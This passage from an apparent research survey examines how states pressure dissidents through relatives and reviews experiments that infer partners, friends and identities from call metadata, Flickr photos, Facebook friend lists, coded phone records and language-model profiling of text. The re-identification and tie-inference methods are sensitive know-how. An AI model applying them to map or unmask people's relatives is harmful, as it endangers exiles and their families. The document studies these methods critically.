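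Those who did have strong ties found that influence ran both ways. Many agreed that the factories should close. Neighbours called some of them traitors, and an elderly protester silenced one by telling him that her generation was protesting for the young. Village heads had won election partly by promising to deal with the pollution. When officials asked one head to speak on their behalf, he briefly praised the work team, then warned of a life-and-death struggle with the factories.

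The method had some successes. A man who sold snacks and occasionally joined the protest gave up after one chat with his older brother, a retired official, but he lived about five kilometres from the park and had suffered little from it. Team members from the area could also approach the camp without being beaten, and they calmed some confrontations. Deng and O'Brien conclude that pressure through relatives works when the state has a strong hold over the persuader and the persuader is close to the protester. The case supports the second condition well. The evidence for success elsewhere is thinner because it comes from press reports and officials, who have reason to credit their own persuaders.

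### The labour it takes

In their later article, O'Brien and Deng call the method labour-intensive and argue that only a state with large resources could consider it. Hejian county, in Hebei, drew up a seven-page table of 231 homeowners and their kin, matched each homeowner with an organisation that employed a relative, and told the organisations to get results. The city of Kaifeng charged its hospitals 5,000 yuan for every employee's relative who ignored a demolition order. Software could produce Hejian's table very quickly, but people would still have to hold 231 difficult conversations as long as the pressure depends on relatives speaking to the homeowners.

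O'Brien and Deng also see this method as a sign of weakness. Officials send relatives to persuade people because many citizens no longer work for the state and because crackdowns bring bad publicity. Persuaders with private jobs are also harder to pressure. The central government issued an urgent circular banning demolition "by implicating homeowners' relatives", but local officials continued the practice.

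In the 2010s local governments in at least ten provinces saved labour by letting residents elect redevelopment committees and requiring every household to agree before work could begin. Committee members, who wanted new housing, shamed the last holdouts with public charts and loudspeakers. They did not need kinship ties or threats from employers. This qualifies the lesson of Dongyang, because weak ties can be enough when many neighbours who want the result press one person. The evidence is selective, since the article draws on 35 demolition disputes that Chinese newspapers reported between 2004 and 2013, and newspapers are more likely to report scandals than quiet agreements.

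### Exiles and the relatives they left behind

Exiles have described proxy punishment to several teams of researchers. In *Going after the family*, Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy (2022) pooled 246 interviews with activists abroad from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya. They looked only at pressure on relatives who were not politically active themselves, so that the relatives' own conduct could not explain it.

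Interviewees described beatings, detention, threats, forced public denunciations, lost work or papers, and travel bans, and families often faced several of these at once. Syrian authorities arrested the brother and a colleague of an exiled journalist, who saw this as an attempt to bring him home. Two years later the families learned that both men had died in prison. Iranian state television showed the sister of the women's rights campaigner Masih Alinejad criticising her. The Egyptian state refused identity cards to one activist's family, who then could not work legally.

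This evidence doesn't show how common such pressure is, with one partial exception. In a 2017 internal survey at the BBC's Persian service, 85 journalists, more than half of the staff, reported that the authorities had interrogated their relatives in Iran. Because the staff was a known group, the survey gives some indication of how common the practice was there, though not among Iranian exiles in general.

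Amnesty International's *Nowhere feels safe* (2020) gathered accounts from about 400 Uyghurs, Kazakhs and others from Xinjiang, living in 22 countries, through interviews and an online questionnaire. Of these, 181 had received threats when they tried to speak out, and officials had asked at least 26 to inform on others. Amnesty circulated the questionnaire among trusted Uyghur contacts, so the proportion who were threatened can't be used as an estimate for the whole diaspora.

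When police control contact with relatives, they can offer calls or news in exchange for cooperation. Chinese security agents sent a Uyghur in the United States a video of his father asking him to cooperate. They said they could arrange regular video calls and passports for his parents, but would not say what they wanted in return. He stopped replying, and in August 2019 he still had no news of his family. Another man, now in Germany, reached relatives in Xinjiang in April 2020 on a call that a police officer had arranged. According to Amnesty's website *Like we were enemies in a war*, the officer offered news of the man's detained sister in exchange for information. He refused, and he has not been able to speak to his family since.

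The authorities sometimes state the link between an exile's conduct and a relative's fate. In Amnesty International's *Guilt by association*, one man describes a call from police who were in his house in China. They had his son ask him to come home and said the family would go to the camps if he did not. In other cases the exile has to infer the link. Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist in the United States, believes the authorities took her sister in 2018 because of a speech Abbas had made days earlier. The timing supports her belief, but an interviewer cannot rule out another reason when the authorities give none.

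### Silence, broken contact and open defiance

Moss and colleagues sort the exiles' responses into three groups. Some went silent, some fought back openly, and most did something in between, staying active while trying to shield their families. An Iranian editor shouted at his father on the phone so that anyone listening would think they had fallen out. A Syrian blocked his whole family on Facebook, and another sent messages only through an aunt in Saudi Arabia. Others hid their names or faces. In the earlier invented example, Tomas could stop ringing Ana on Sundays, which would empty the call log, but the family register would still list her as his sister.

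Those who spoke out usually had a strong commitment and outside support, such as an employer, politicians or a large audience. An Egyptian human rights defender in Germany threatened to publicise his father's arrest through members of parliament and journalists. The pressure eased for a time, then increased again after he met European officials. Several people had decided that silence would not protect anyone. One Iranian editor said his colleagues had concluded that if they stepped back, the authorities would know they had found a weak point. Kalyvas's argument about punishment imposed regardless of conduct would predict this reaction.

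The explanation based on commitment and support is plausible but partly circular, because Moss and colleagues judged commitment in part by whether people led or regularly joined protests. Their silent group is also unusual in that its members were in the sample of activists only because the 2011 uprisings later led them to speak out.

Calls home and social media posts expose family ties, and AI companies have reported that some users compile profiles of exiles with language models. A Uyghur in the Netherlands deleted the Chinese messaging service WeChat after a former classmate, now in the security police, asked him to gather information on other Uyghurs. Deleting an app reduces the exposure, but for many of Amnesty's interviewees WeChat was the only way to reach their relatives.

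### Whom Hong Kong's protesters trusted

During Hong Kong's protests of 2019 and 2020, people had to decide, often within minutes, whom to rely on. For *Relational tactics and trust in high-risk activism*, Ho (2024) interviewed 28 activists, mostly students, and eight older supporters who gave money, shelter or other help. He found that they handled trust in three ways.

The protesters kept encounters with strangers short and anonymous. Volunteer drivers took them home in near silence, and passengers got out at a well-known place rather than at their own door. For riskier work, they relied on people they already knew. Of the 28 activists, 25 had joined small teams, often of classmates, neighbours or colleagues. Supporters who funded a team tended to deal with only one member, so the others knew little about them. Protesters also built new ties. Some young people whose parents had thrown them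 out, or even reported them to the police, lived together, and older protesters looked after them like parents. These young people were in danger from their families and found refuge with new acquaintances, the opposite of what a kinship register would suggest.

The ties that made the teams effective also made them fragile. Many teams dissolved as soon as the police arrested one member, because activists had heard that mainland Chinese officers released people in exchange for informing. Ho reports that this belief was widespread but does not establish how often such releases happened.

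When Hong Kong's national security law took effect in mid-2020, many people closed or renamed their social media pages, partly to keep security agents from looking through their contacts. Nathan Law, a prominent democrat who had gone into exile in Britain, publicly renounced his ties to his family to protect them. Such declarations did not stop police from questioning exiles' relatives and friends, up to 22 of whom were brought in three years after the law. Ho expects anonymous help, such as online donations, to outlast the other two forms of help because it doesn't depend on personal ties.

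Ho warns that his interviewees' accounts may be biased. His sample also reverses the proportions of the movement, with more than three activists for every supporter. In a telephone survey in November 2019, 32.5 percent of respondents said they had helped protesters with things like money or lifts, and 4.1 percent said they had clashed with the police. Ho could therefore say least about the people who helped quietly and took the fewest risks.

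### Who was able to talk

The people most silenced by pressure are the hardest to interview. Amnesty International spoke to 128 people for *Like We Were Enemies in a War* (2021), including 55 former detainees of the Xinjiang camps. Interviews generally lasted four to twelve hours, and 44 of the 55 had never told any part of their story in public. Amnesty interviewed nobody inside Xinjiang, because talking could have put people there in a camp.

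According to Amnesty, people who obtained permission to travel abroad after 2017 seem to have needed a foreign connection, usually citizenship or close family. They also needed at least one guarantor in Xinjiang, who agreed in writing to go to a camp if the traveller talked about the camps or failed to return on time. Because the guarantor had signed this agreement, the state did not have to infer which relationship it could use to put pressure on the traveller.

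The rule also affected the evidence. Most of Amnesty's interviewees were Kazakh, although Uyghurs outnumber Kazakhs in Xinjiang by about seven to one, and two organisations in Kazakhstan helped arrange many of the interviews. The former detainees can describe in detail how an official used a father or a guarantor against them, but their accounts cannot show how often this happened to Uyghurs who had no family abroad and never got out.

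Researchers for the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Your Family Will Suffer* tried to count cases by reviewing published news reports and interviewing ten Uyghurs. According to Radio Free Asia's *New report finds China’s repression of Uyghurs continues outside its borders*, they found more than 5,500 warnings and threats in 22 countries. That number is a minimum, because people who have been threatened into silence are unlikely to talk to journalists.

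Amnesty ran into the same difficulty when it went back to families it had already interviewed. Its website had featured 126 missing or detained people. By August 2025 it had learned that at least 12 of them were free, and it could confirm that only one detainee had been allowed to communicate with a relative abroad. It took down 37 of the stories because it could no longer reach the relatives who had told them, though some of those relatives may simply have changed their phone numbers.

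## Statistical studies of whether such control works and what it costs

Interviews can show how pressure on a family works, but not how often it succeeds. To estimate that, researchers compare recorded outcomes, such as attacks, strikes, arrests or wages, between places or months with more coercion and those with less. The main studies of this kind cover East Germany, Poland, the Palestinian territories and China.

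### Comparing like with like

The main difficulty in these studies is that police go where they expect trouble. If a town has many informers and many strikes, the informers may have provoked the strikes or been sent there because of them.

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied whether Stasi informers damaged trust and earnings after German reunification. Across all the counties in their data, people from the more heavily watched ones trusted strangers slightly more than other East Germans did. In comparisons of only neighbouring counties, people from the more heavily watched ones trusted strangers less. The researchers think the Stasi may have placed more informers where trust and economic prospects were already better.

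*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) dealt with a similar problem in studying house demolitions during the second Palestinian uprising. More violent districts tended to have both more demolitions of attackers' homes by the Israeli army and more suicide attackers, a correlation people sometimes cite as proof that demolitions backfire. When the study compared each district with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all districts in a given year, demolitions were associated with fewer attackers.

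### Deterrence and backlash

Between October 2000 and December 2005, 150 Palestinians carried out or attempted suicide attacks. In that period the Israeli army demolished 628 homes of attackers, or of people it suspected or had convicted of involvement in violence against Israelis. About 4,070 people lived in them. Because a suicide attacker can't be punished afterwards, the threat has to work through the people the attacker leaves behind, which makes this a very pure form of proxy punishment.

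Benmelech and colleagues counted the attackers who came from each of 16 districts, month by month. They took the attackers' home towns from the Israeli Security Agency and the demolitions from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group. When punitive demolitions in a district rose by one standard deviation, or about two houses a month, 11.7 percent fewer attackers came from that district in the following month. The effect then faded, and it did not spread to other districts. Because the average district sent one attacker about every seven months, the reduction amounts to only one fewer attacker per district in nearly five years of demolishing at the higher rate.

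In 2004 and 2005 the army also demolished 1,172 houses because of where they stood, such as along the Egyptian border or beside roads that settlers used, without accusing the occupants of anything. After a one-standard-deviation rise in these precautionary demolitions, about eight houses, the number of attackers from the district rose by 48.7 percent. This finding is much less certain than the first. Only 28 of the 150 attackers date from those two years. The result is statistically significant only for whole districts, not individual towns, and only if the researchers leave out Rafah, where more than half of these demolitions took place.

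Benmelech and colleagues call the punitive demolitions selective and the precautionary ones indiscriminate. Neither kind was selective by Kalyvas's standard of individual guilt, because an attacker's mother had done no more wrong than a family living by the border. But a potential attacker could protect his mother's house by not attacking, while a family by the border could do nothing to save theirs.

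Relatives may have prevented some attacks. Israeli officials described families who contacted the army to stop an attack and save their house. General Udi Shani, who led a commission on the policy, told The New Republic that most of the military and security professionals supported demolitions because of such cases. His commission opposed the policy anyway, partly on moral grounds and partly because of how it looked. If these cases were common, the demolitions worked by turning relatives into informers as well as by frightening attackers, and researchers cannot separate the two effects using the monthly counts.

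Benmelech and colleagues also cannot fully separate the effect of demolitions from that of the army's other actions. They could not control for arrests because the data did not show where the arrests took place. Their estimate hardly changed when they excluded cases in which the army had demolished a house in direct retaliation for a recent attack, when it was most likely to be taking other measures too. They counted only suicide attacks, and they warn that other kinds of attack may have increased. They attribute the start and end of the campaign of suicide attacks more to politics than to any military measure.

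The best-known statistical claim that surveillance provokes resistance comes from communist Poland, and it has weakened since its first publication. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, corrected errors in an article published three years earlier. They tested whether secret police officers reduced resistance in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, 49 of which had at least one officer at some point between 1945 and 1989. They measured protest by counting 276 strikes by the trade union Solidarność between 1980 and 1986. They measured quieter resistance, which they call sabotage, by the value of the unpaid Saturday work that the state expected from citizens between 1975 and 1979, which many people evaded by signing the attendance list and then doing nothing.

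Because police go where they expect trouble, Hager and Krakowski used differences in surveillance that arose from the recruitment of priests. In the early years of communist rule, the secret police recruited some Catholic priests as informers, and these priests helped to recruit others. The Church opposed the recruitment and had decided where each priest served, mostly by filling vacancies. A town with a compromised priest therefore probably got more surveillance for reasons unrelated to local politics. Statisticians call such an outside source of variation an instrument.

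In the original article, each additional officer was associated with more protest and less sabotage. The corrected analysis, which fully adjusts for differences between towns, cuts the effect on protest from 0.15 to 0.04 of a standard deviation per officer, too little to distinguish from zero. The fall in sabotage grows from 0.13 to 0.17. Hager and Krakowski reply that they have other evidence for the effect on protest and that the corrected analysis rests on few observations. Comparing the same towns from year to year, without the priests, does show a clear increase in protest, but the police may have sent officers where they expected strikes.

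Testimonies from dissidents help explain how surveillance could produce protesters. Anger was the emotion they linked most prominently to being watched. Suspicion also mattered, because anyone might be an informer and people wanted to prove they were not. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike before they would trust him.

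Hager and Krakowski attribute the fall in sabotage to the discipline of the protest movement, whose leaders did not want to give the government an excuse for violence. The dates do not fit this well, since their sabotage figures stop in 1979 and Solidarność began in 1980. Ordinary caution may be a better explanation, because a worker whose supervisor might report him has good reason to do his job. The study's interviewees did not mention fear, but most were dissidents, the people least likely to have given in to it.

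The demolitions and the Polish evidence together fit Kalyvas's argument that punishment deters people when it depends on what they do. A person could stop shirking on Saturdays but could not stop the secret police from watching. Zdzisław Mnich, a union leader whom they followed for over ten years, concluded that they would watch him however he behaved, so he distributed leaflets.

Backlash is not inevitable, though. Benmelech and colleagues cite Jason Lyall's finding that indiscriminate violence by the Russian army in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks. Kalyvas had accepted that this could happen where one side is far stronger. Angry Poles could join a union and angry Palestinians could join armed factions, but people with no such group to join may well stay quiet.

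### Obtaining consent through a lineage leader

A government can also win over someone people already trust. Mattingly studied this in Chinese villages, asking whether land seizures became more likely when the leader of a lineage group, whose members share a surname and a known ancestor, took a post in village government.

According to Mattingly, the Chinese state took in more than $600 billion in 2012 by seizing land and auctioning the right to use it. A single acre of seized land can bring local government ten times the roughly $15,000 that an average village spends on public services in a year.

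He used three kinds of evidence. First he compared two villages in eastern Guangdong with similar incomes, schooling and distance from the city. In one, which he calls Headwater, lineage leaders had stayed out of village government and no land had been seized. In Peng Village, the village chief was also the lineage's unofficial leader, whom people consulted about weddings and quarrels. In 2009 the chief and the Communist Party secretary handed about 30 plots to an entrepreneur from a nearby city. They won over the heads of the big families before approaching the small ones, and most villagers knew little about the plan until it was too late to organise against it.

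Then he ran a survey experiment, in which villagers responded more favourably to a land seizure if lineage leaders endorsed it. Finally, in a national survey, he found that a seizure was 14 to 20 percent more likely when a lineage leader had become a village official. The national figure doesn't establish that the appointment caused the seizure, because township officials have a good deal of influence over who holds village posts and may bring in a lineage leader when they already want the land. The experiment avoids that problem, but villagers' answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they would do if their land were being taken.

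Villagers did not stay persuaded. In an *Online Appendix* (2016), Mattingly compared villages that had lost land with villages that had not, adjusting for wealth (estimated from night-time brightness), location, terrain and province. Land seizures in general were not associated with more collective petitions to the authorities, but petitions rose sharply where a lineage leader had carried out the seizure.

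Mattingly explains this with a repeated game. A leader who deals with the same families every year gains by treating them fairly, because they will treat him fairly the next year. But a land deal is a single chance to make far more than their goodwill is worth over the years, so he takes it and the families stop cooperating with him. A relationship map may therefore correctly identify the person everyone trusts, and the government may use up that trust in one deal. Mattingly also accepts earlier research showing that the same lineages can help villagers by pressing officials to pave roads and repair schools.

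### Lost trust and lower earnings

The East German study is the only one of the five to measure trust directly, though long after the coercion had ended. Lichter and colleagues calculated the share of informers in each county's population in the 1980s. It averaged 0.38 percent, or about one person in 260, and ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. These shares are lower than the one in 85 given earlier because they include only informers who actively spied. The economists then used a household survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990, and assigned each person to the county where they had lived in 1989.

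Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. These counties had the same laws, which the government made centrally, but different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office decided for itself how to recruit them. They also predicted each county's share of informers from the average for the rest of its district, to exclude causes specific to that county.

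They report the effect of one standard deviation more informers, an increase of 0.14 percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 of a standard deviation lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
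| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

Just after reunification, people in counties the Stasi had watched heavily were already less interested in politics. The gap in earnings opened only in the mid-1990s and was still measurable in the late 2000s. Turnout was also lower in the 1990 elections, before citizens could read their files, so the damage did not come only from learning who had informed on them. The effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi.

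The method assumes that neighbouring counties differed in no relevant way except the number of informers. Lichter and colleagues checked voting, unemployment and religion in the 1920s and 1930s and found no differences that matched the later pattern of spying. Another problem is that a district office that recruited many informers probably used its other methods more too. The district of Magdeburg, with 8 percent of the population, accounted for 17 percent of tapped telephone conversations. The Stasi could also keep a student out of university, and Lichter and colleagues find that shorter education explains much of the loss of income. They link the shorter education to mistrust, but some people may have had less schooling because an official denied them a place.

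Several of these governments probably caused lasting mistrust whether or not their punishments deterred anyone. In East Germany the Stasi punished dissidents for what they had done and often punished their relatives too, so the loss of trust there comes from both kinds of coercion. Nobody has similarly measured long-term trust among the families whose houses the Israeli army demolished. The surge of petitions in Chinese villages also suggests mistrust, but it doesn't show how people felt ten years later.

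### Digital surveillance in China

Hager and Krakowski, who call the idea speculative, suggest that surveillance by software may provoke people less than surveillance by neighbourhood informers, because people cannot see it and have less reason to suspect their friends. The effect of digital surveillance on government policy is better documented.

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that because citizens hide their opinions, a dictator's government cannot tell a few determined opponents from the many who are mildly discontented. It therefore spends money on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps the mildly discontented from joining a protest. If surveillance reveals who the determined opponents are, the government can arrest them and has less need to please the rest.

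Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase consisted mainly of population databases, tools for tracking identity cards and internet surveillance. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests in counties that had finished the system with changes over the same period in counties that had not. After completion, spending on public security and the number of political prisoners rose. Spending on welfare and agriculture fell, as did the provision of other public goods.

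A county that foresaw unrest might have installed the system early and would have made more arrests anyway. Xu tried to rule this out by allowing for each county's earlier record and matching counties with similar histories. Some of the extra security spending may have gone on the system itself, so the number of prisoners is better evidence of repression. If Xu is right, more accurate targeting did not mean less repression, and some of the harm fell on people the police had no interest in arresting.

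Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and revise their estimate of the risk. The deterrent effect of demolitions faded much faster, within months, but in both cases a threat seems to lose force when people do not see it carried out. Their related article, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), uses two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents to study how reactions depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether people know the state intends it for control. Surveys on this subject are hard to interpret because people who feel watched may be careful about what they tell a researcher.

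### Separating the map from force and fear

Almost none of these studies include data on relationship maps. The researchers measured things that accompany mapping, such as informers, police officers or a new computer system. Each of these could have an effect even if nobody knew who was tied to whom.

| Study | What varied | Ties the researchers could see | What else could produce the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
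| Lichter and colleagues | informers per inhabitant | none | blocked careers, tapped telephones |
| Hager and Krakowski | officers per municipality | none | a larger police presence of any kind |
| Benmelech and colleagues | demolished houses | attacker and family home | arrests, fear of the army |
| Mattingly | lineage leaders in office | leader and lineage | officials who already wanted the land |
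| Xu | completed police system | none | more money for the police |

Lichter and colleagues partly separate the effect of what the police know from the effect of force. When they controlled for the number of political arrests in each county, the effect of informers barely changed, so visible force does not account for it. But fear of informers could still explain it, and, as with the Okhrana, that fear does not depend on how much the police really know.

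A cleaner test would compare two places with the same number of police and equally harsh punishments, where only one police force knew who was related to whom. Xu's comparison of counties comes closest, because the Golden Shield gave the police new information, but it also gave them tracking tools and probably new staff and equipment.

The missing comparison matters for judging what AI would add. Suppose the police detain Pavel and Tomas stops writing. A dataset of detentions and articles would record a success, but not whether the police found Pavel through software, a paper register or a neighbour. Better software would help them only if finding Pavel had been the hard part. Finding the house to demolish was probably not the hard part for the Israeli army, which needed only an attacker's name and address. It spent much of the time before a demolition establishing the suspect's role and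 waiting for the Supreme Court's authorisation.

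## Experiments on inferring relationships from digital traces

The police can identify Pavel as Tomas's brother from a family register, but the register does not list the friend Tomas confides in, the woman he lives with but has not married, or the editor who pays for his articles. Since the late 2000s, researchers have tested how well software can estimate such ties from digital traces.

In most of the experiments, researchers take people whose ties or identities they already know, hide the answers, and count how often the software recovers them. Recall is the share of the hidden answers that the software finds, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. If there are 40 partners to find and the software makes 12 guesses, 10 of them right, its recall is 25 percent and its precision is 83 percent. A system that guesses only when a match looks strong will usually have high precision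 and low recall.

### Calls and time spent together

People call their close contacts more often than their other contacts, and at different hours. Phones can also detect one another within a few metres by Bluetooth, so a log of nearby devices shows who spends time together. A colleague appears in these logs during office hours, while a friend may also appear on Saturday night.

For *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data*, Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009) gave 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology phones that logged calls and nearby devices, and separately asked them who their friends were. From the logs alone, they could infer 95 percent of the friendships. But the participants all belonged to one university, and the software only had to distinguish friends from colleagues and classmates, not identify someone's friends among the residents of a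 city.

Later researchers studied more people using less detailed records. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University collected phone metadata, meaning the numbers, times and lengths of calls and texts without their content. According to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*, 823 volunteers installed an app that sent the team records of 251,788 calls and more than 1.2 million texts over eight months.

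In early results from the project, *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) split the search for a romantic partner into two problems. Identifying the partner's number was fairly easy. Among people with a partner, the partner's number was the most called for over 60 percent and the most texted for over 70 percent. Determining whether someone had a partner at all was harder. The software could detect about six in ten people with partners while misclassifying relatively few single people, but detecting more than eight in ten meant wrongly classifying one in three single people as having partners.

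The team's full article appeared in 2016. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that the team's accuracy in inferring relationship status and identifying partners was consistently above 50 percent. That is good for picking one partner from a long list of contacts but weak for a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss is right half the time. The researchers also identified the current city of 57 percent of participants by assuming that people mostly phone businesses near home. They identified the holders of 82 percent of the phone numbers they looked up, using free searches and one commercial database.

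Mayer and his colleagues called their sample small and unrepresentative, in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reproduced. They checked their guesses against Facebook profiles and suggested that subscriber records and cell-tower locations would allow better tests. Phone companies have both kinds of data, and governments that can compel them to disclose it can get it too.

Chicago Policy Review reports that until 2013 the National Security Agency's rules gave its analysts legal access to the phone records of most Americans. They also estimated that a search limited to two hops and 18 months of records would still lead from one suspect's number to about 25,000 subscribers, even after excluding numbers that people all over the country call. The Okhrana's chart of Savinkov also went two steps out, but it fitted on a sheet three feet wide. Nearly all of the 25,000 would be strangers to the suspect,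 so a hop count is a poor guide to who matters to him.

### Photographs taken in the same place

Two strangers may photograph the same square on the same afternoon, but they are much less likely to coincide again in another city a month later, and each further coincidence makes chance a less likely explanation. In 2010 David Crandall and colleagues tested this idea on about 38 million photographs that half a million people had posted to Flickr, a photo-sharing site. According to a news report that Marot copied to a photography forum, as few as three coincidences at different times and places made it highly probable that two people had a social connection on the site. Gizmodo's *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* points out that photographs of landmarks with no people in them can be enough.

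Crandall told the reporter that big events cause errors, because thousands of strangers photograph the same concert. Political demonstrations cause the same errors. Two people who post pictures from three marches in three cities may share a cause without having met, and police who used the method on them would connect regular marchers to one another. The method also misses close friends who rarely post, or who leave their phones at home when they meet.

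Mobile networks record a phone's location whenever it is in use, so they produce denser records than photographs, which show a place only when someone chooses to post them. The Malian platform's function for inferring clandestine meetings presumably applies the same reasoning to mobile network records, which also contain more chance meetings.

### Friend lists

Counting mutual friends tends to pick out colleagues and classmates rather than the most important person in a friend list, because people in the same circle share dozens of friends. A husband may have fewer friends in common with his wife, but he knows a few of her colleagues, her sister and an old schoolfriend, who do not know one another. *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (Backstrom and Kleinberg, 2013) calls this pattern dispersion, which is high when a couple's mutual friends are poorly connected among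 themselves.

They compared dispersion with a count of mutual friends on about 1.3 million Facebook users aged 20 or over who had between 50 and 2,000 friends and had named a partner on their profile. They hid the partner's identity and ranked each user's friends by each measure. The friend with the most mutual friends was the partner in 24.7 percent of cases, and the friend with the highest dispersion was the partner in 50.6 percent. Random guessing would be right at most 2 percent of the time. Dispersion worked better for married users (60.7 percent) than for those who were "in a relationship" (34.4 percent), and best for married men in the United States (76.9 percent). A system that also used messages, photographs and profile visits, which Facebook has but outsiders mostly do not, found the partner 70.5 percent of the time.

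Many of the wrong answers were relatives. For married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse or a family member in more than 75 percent of cases. An official looking for someone to put pressure on may find a sister as useful as a wife, so a wrong answer in the experiment could still serve his purpose.

Like the phone researchers, Backstrom and Kleinberg had difficulty telling whether a person had a partner at all. They tested whether software could identify which of about 129,000 users, 40 percent of them single, were in a relationship. Guessing that everyone was in a relationship would be right 59.8 percent of the time. Using friend lists raised accuracy to 61.6 percent, and adding age, gender, country and time on the site raised it to 68.3 percent. They explain that single people also have friends who know people in several of their social circles. A ranking of friends always puts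 someone first, even if the user is single, just as every phone has a most-called number.

Friend lists are also slow to reflect new relationships, because couples take time to meet each other's friends. For relationships less than a year old, counting how often a user looked at someone's profile therefore worked better than dispersion. Backstrom and Kleinberg also found informal evidence of errors in the "known" answers, with some young users listing a friend of the same gender as their spouse although the two were not married.

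Much of the later work examined the reverse question of whether a person's pattern of ties could reveal who they are. Other researchers studied people who had never joined a platform.

### People who left no data

A social network can hold records of people who never joined, because friends who join may upload their address books. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, asked whether a company could use this data to infer that two non-members knew each other. They took the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities, treating each university as a complete society. They labelled some students as members and the rest as non-members, and hid the friendships between non-members. They trained the software on four universities and had it predict the hidden friendships at the fifth, which is a stricter test than training and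 predicting within one network.

The model scored at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one pair of non-members who knew each other and one pair who did not, it rated the connected pair higher at least 85 percent of the time. The test covered only pairs of non-members with a member friend in common. Few of these pairs knew each other, so a list of predicted ties could contain many false ones despite the high score. Accuracy rose as more people joined and as more members shared their address books.

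Five years later, Garcia (2017) inferred personal traits rather than ties in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*. Scientific American reports that he used data from Friendster, a now-closed social network, to infer the relationship status and sexual orientation of members' contacts who had no account. The method works because both traits follow regular patterns among friends. Garcia retraced the network's growth and found that accuracy rose with the number of members and with their willingness to share contact lists, and that each factor strengthened the effect of the other.

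Even if Lena, in the invented family, avoided every platform, her number would still appear in the address books that Ana, Josef and his other drivers uploaded. She cannot withdraw it, because they decide whether to share it. The traits Garcia chose are dangerous to have in many countries. Islamic State's village spies had to ask around to find out who was homosexual, but an armed group could estimate this from friends' profiles without using spies. The estimate can also be wrong, and a person blackmailed because of a false one has no profile of their own to offer as evidence against it.

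### Recognising the same person again

Organisations often share call records after replacing the names with codes, and people who fear surveillance change their phones. Both precautions fail if someone's pattern of contacts is distinctive enough to identify them.

*Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 43,606 subscribers of one mobile operator over 35 weeks. The researchers' software learned a profile from a week of a person's calls and texts, then looked for the same person in a coded dataset from an earlier period. With records of the person's contacts and of those contacts' own contacts, it picked the right person in 52 percent of cases and ranked them in its top ten in 77 percent. A 2014 method, which the researchers rebuilt for comparison, had a success rate of 0.3 percent on the same task.

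| Weeks between the two sets of records | Direct contacts only | Contacts and their contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% right | 52.4% right |
| 20 | 5.8% right | 24.3% right |

Adding a third hop raised the one-week figure only to 56.7 percent. People who called and texted more, and who spread their calls and texts evenly among their contacts, were easier to recognise. Creţu and colleagues also tested their method on the Bluetooth logs of 587 university students, the kind of record that Eagle, Pentland and Lazer had collected, and recognised 26 percent of them from direct contacts alone.

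Location and browsing data can also identify people. Creţu and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of location data. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) found that the accuracy of recognising people by their movements fell by only about 0.9 percentage points per week. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2025), the most detailed profiles matched a person's first five hours of web browsing to their next five in 90 percent of cases.

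These results matter for a relationship map because whoever recognises a person in coded records also gets that person's contacts from that period. A dissident who buys a new phone but keeps calling the same people at the same hours may be recognisable. However, the software seems to learn routines. Its accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, so it would probably do worse with someone who has just fled, lost a job or gone into hiding. Every person it looked for in the experiment was also guaranteed to be in the dataset.

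### Language models and ordinary writing

Software can compare call logs and friend lists directly, but most of what people reveal about themselves is in sentences, which until recently an investigator had to read. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that large language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) agree with that study's conclusion that the models pick up clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but cost far less. They also cite AutoProfiler, a later system that inferred personal details from anonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy.

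By 2025 the user no longer had to supply the text. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with web search could estimate a person's age, gender, social class and politics from only a username on X, formerly Twitter. The test covered 1,384 survey participants who had provided the true answers and 48 invented accounts, 21 of which the platform suspended. The paper reports moderate to high accuracy, but the categories were broad. One age band ran from 25 to 64, so a model that placed everyone in that band would often have been right.

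For the invented accounts, which had few posts and little history, the models relied on names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics, which introduced bias. This bias was largely absent for the more active survey participants. People who are afraid tend to post little, so such a system is likely to rely on their names and profile pictures.

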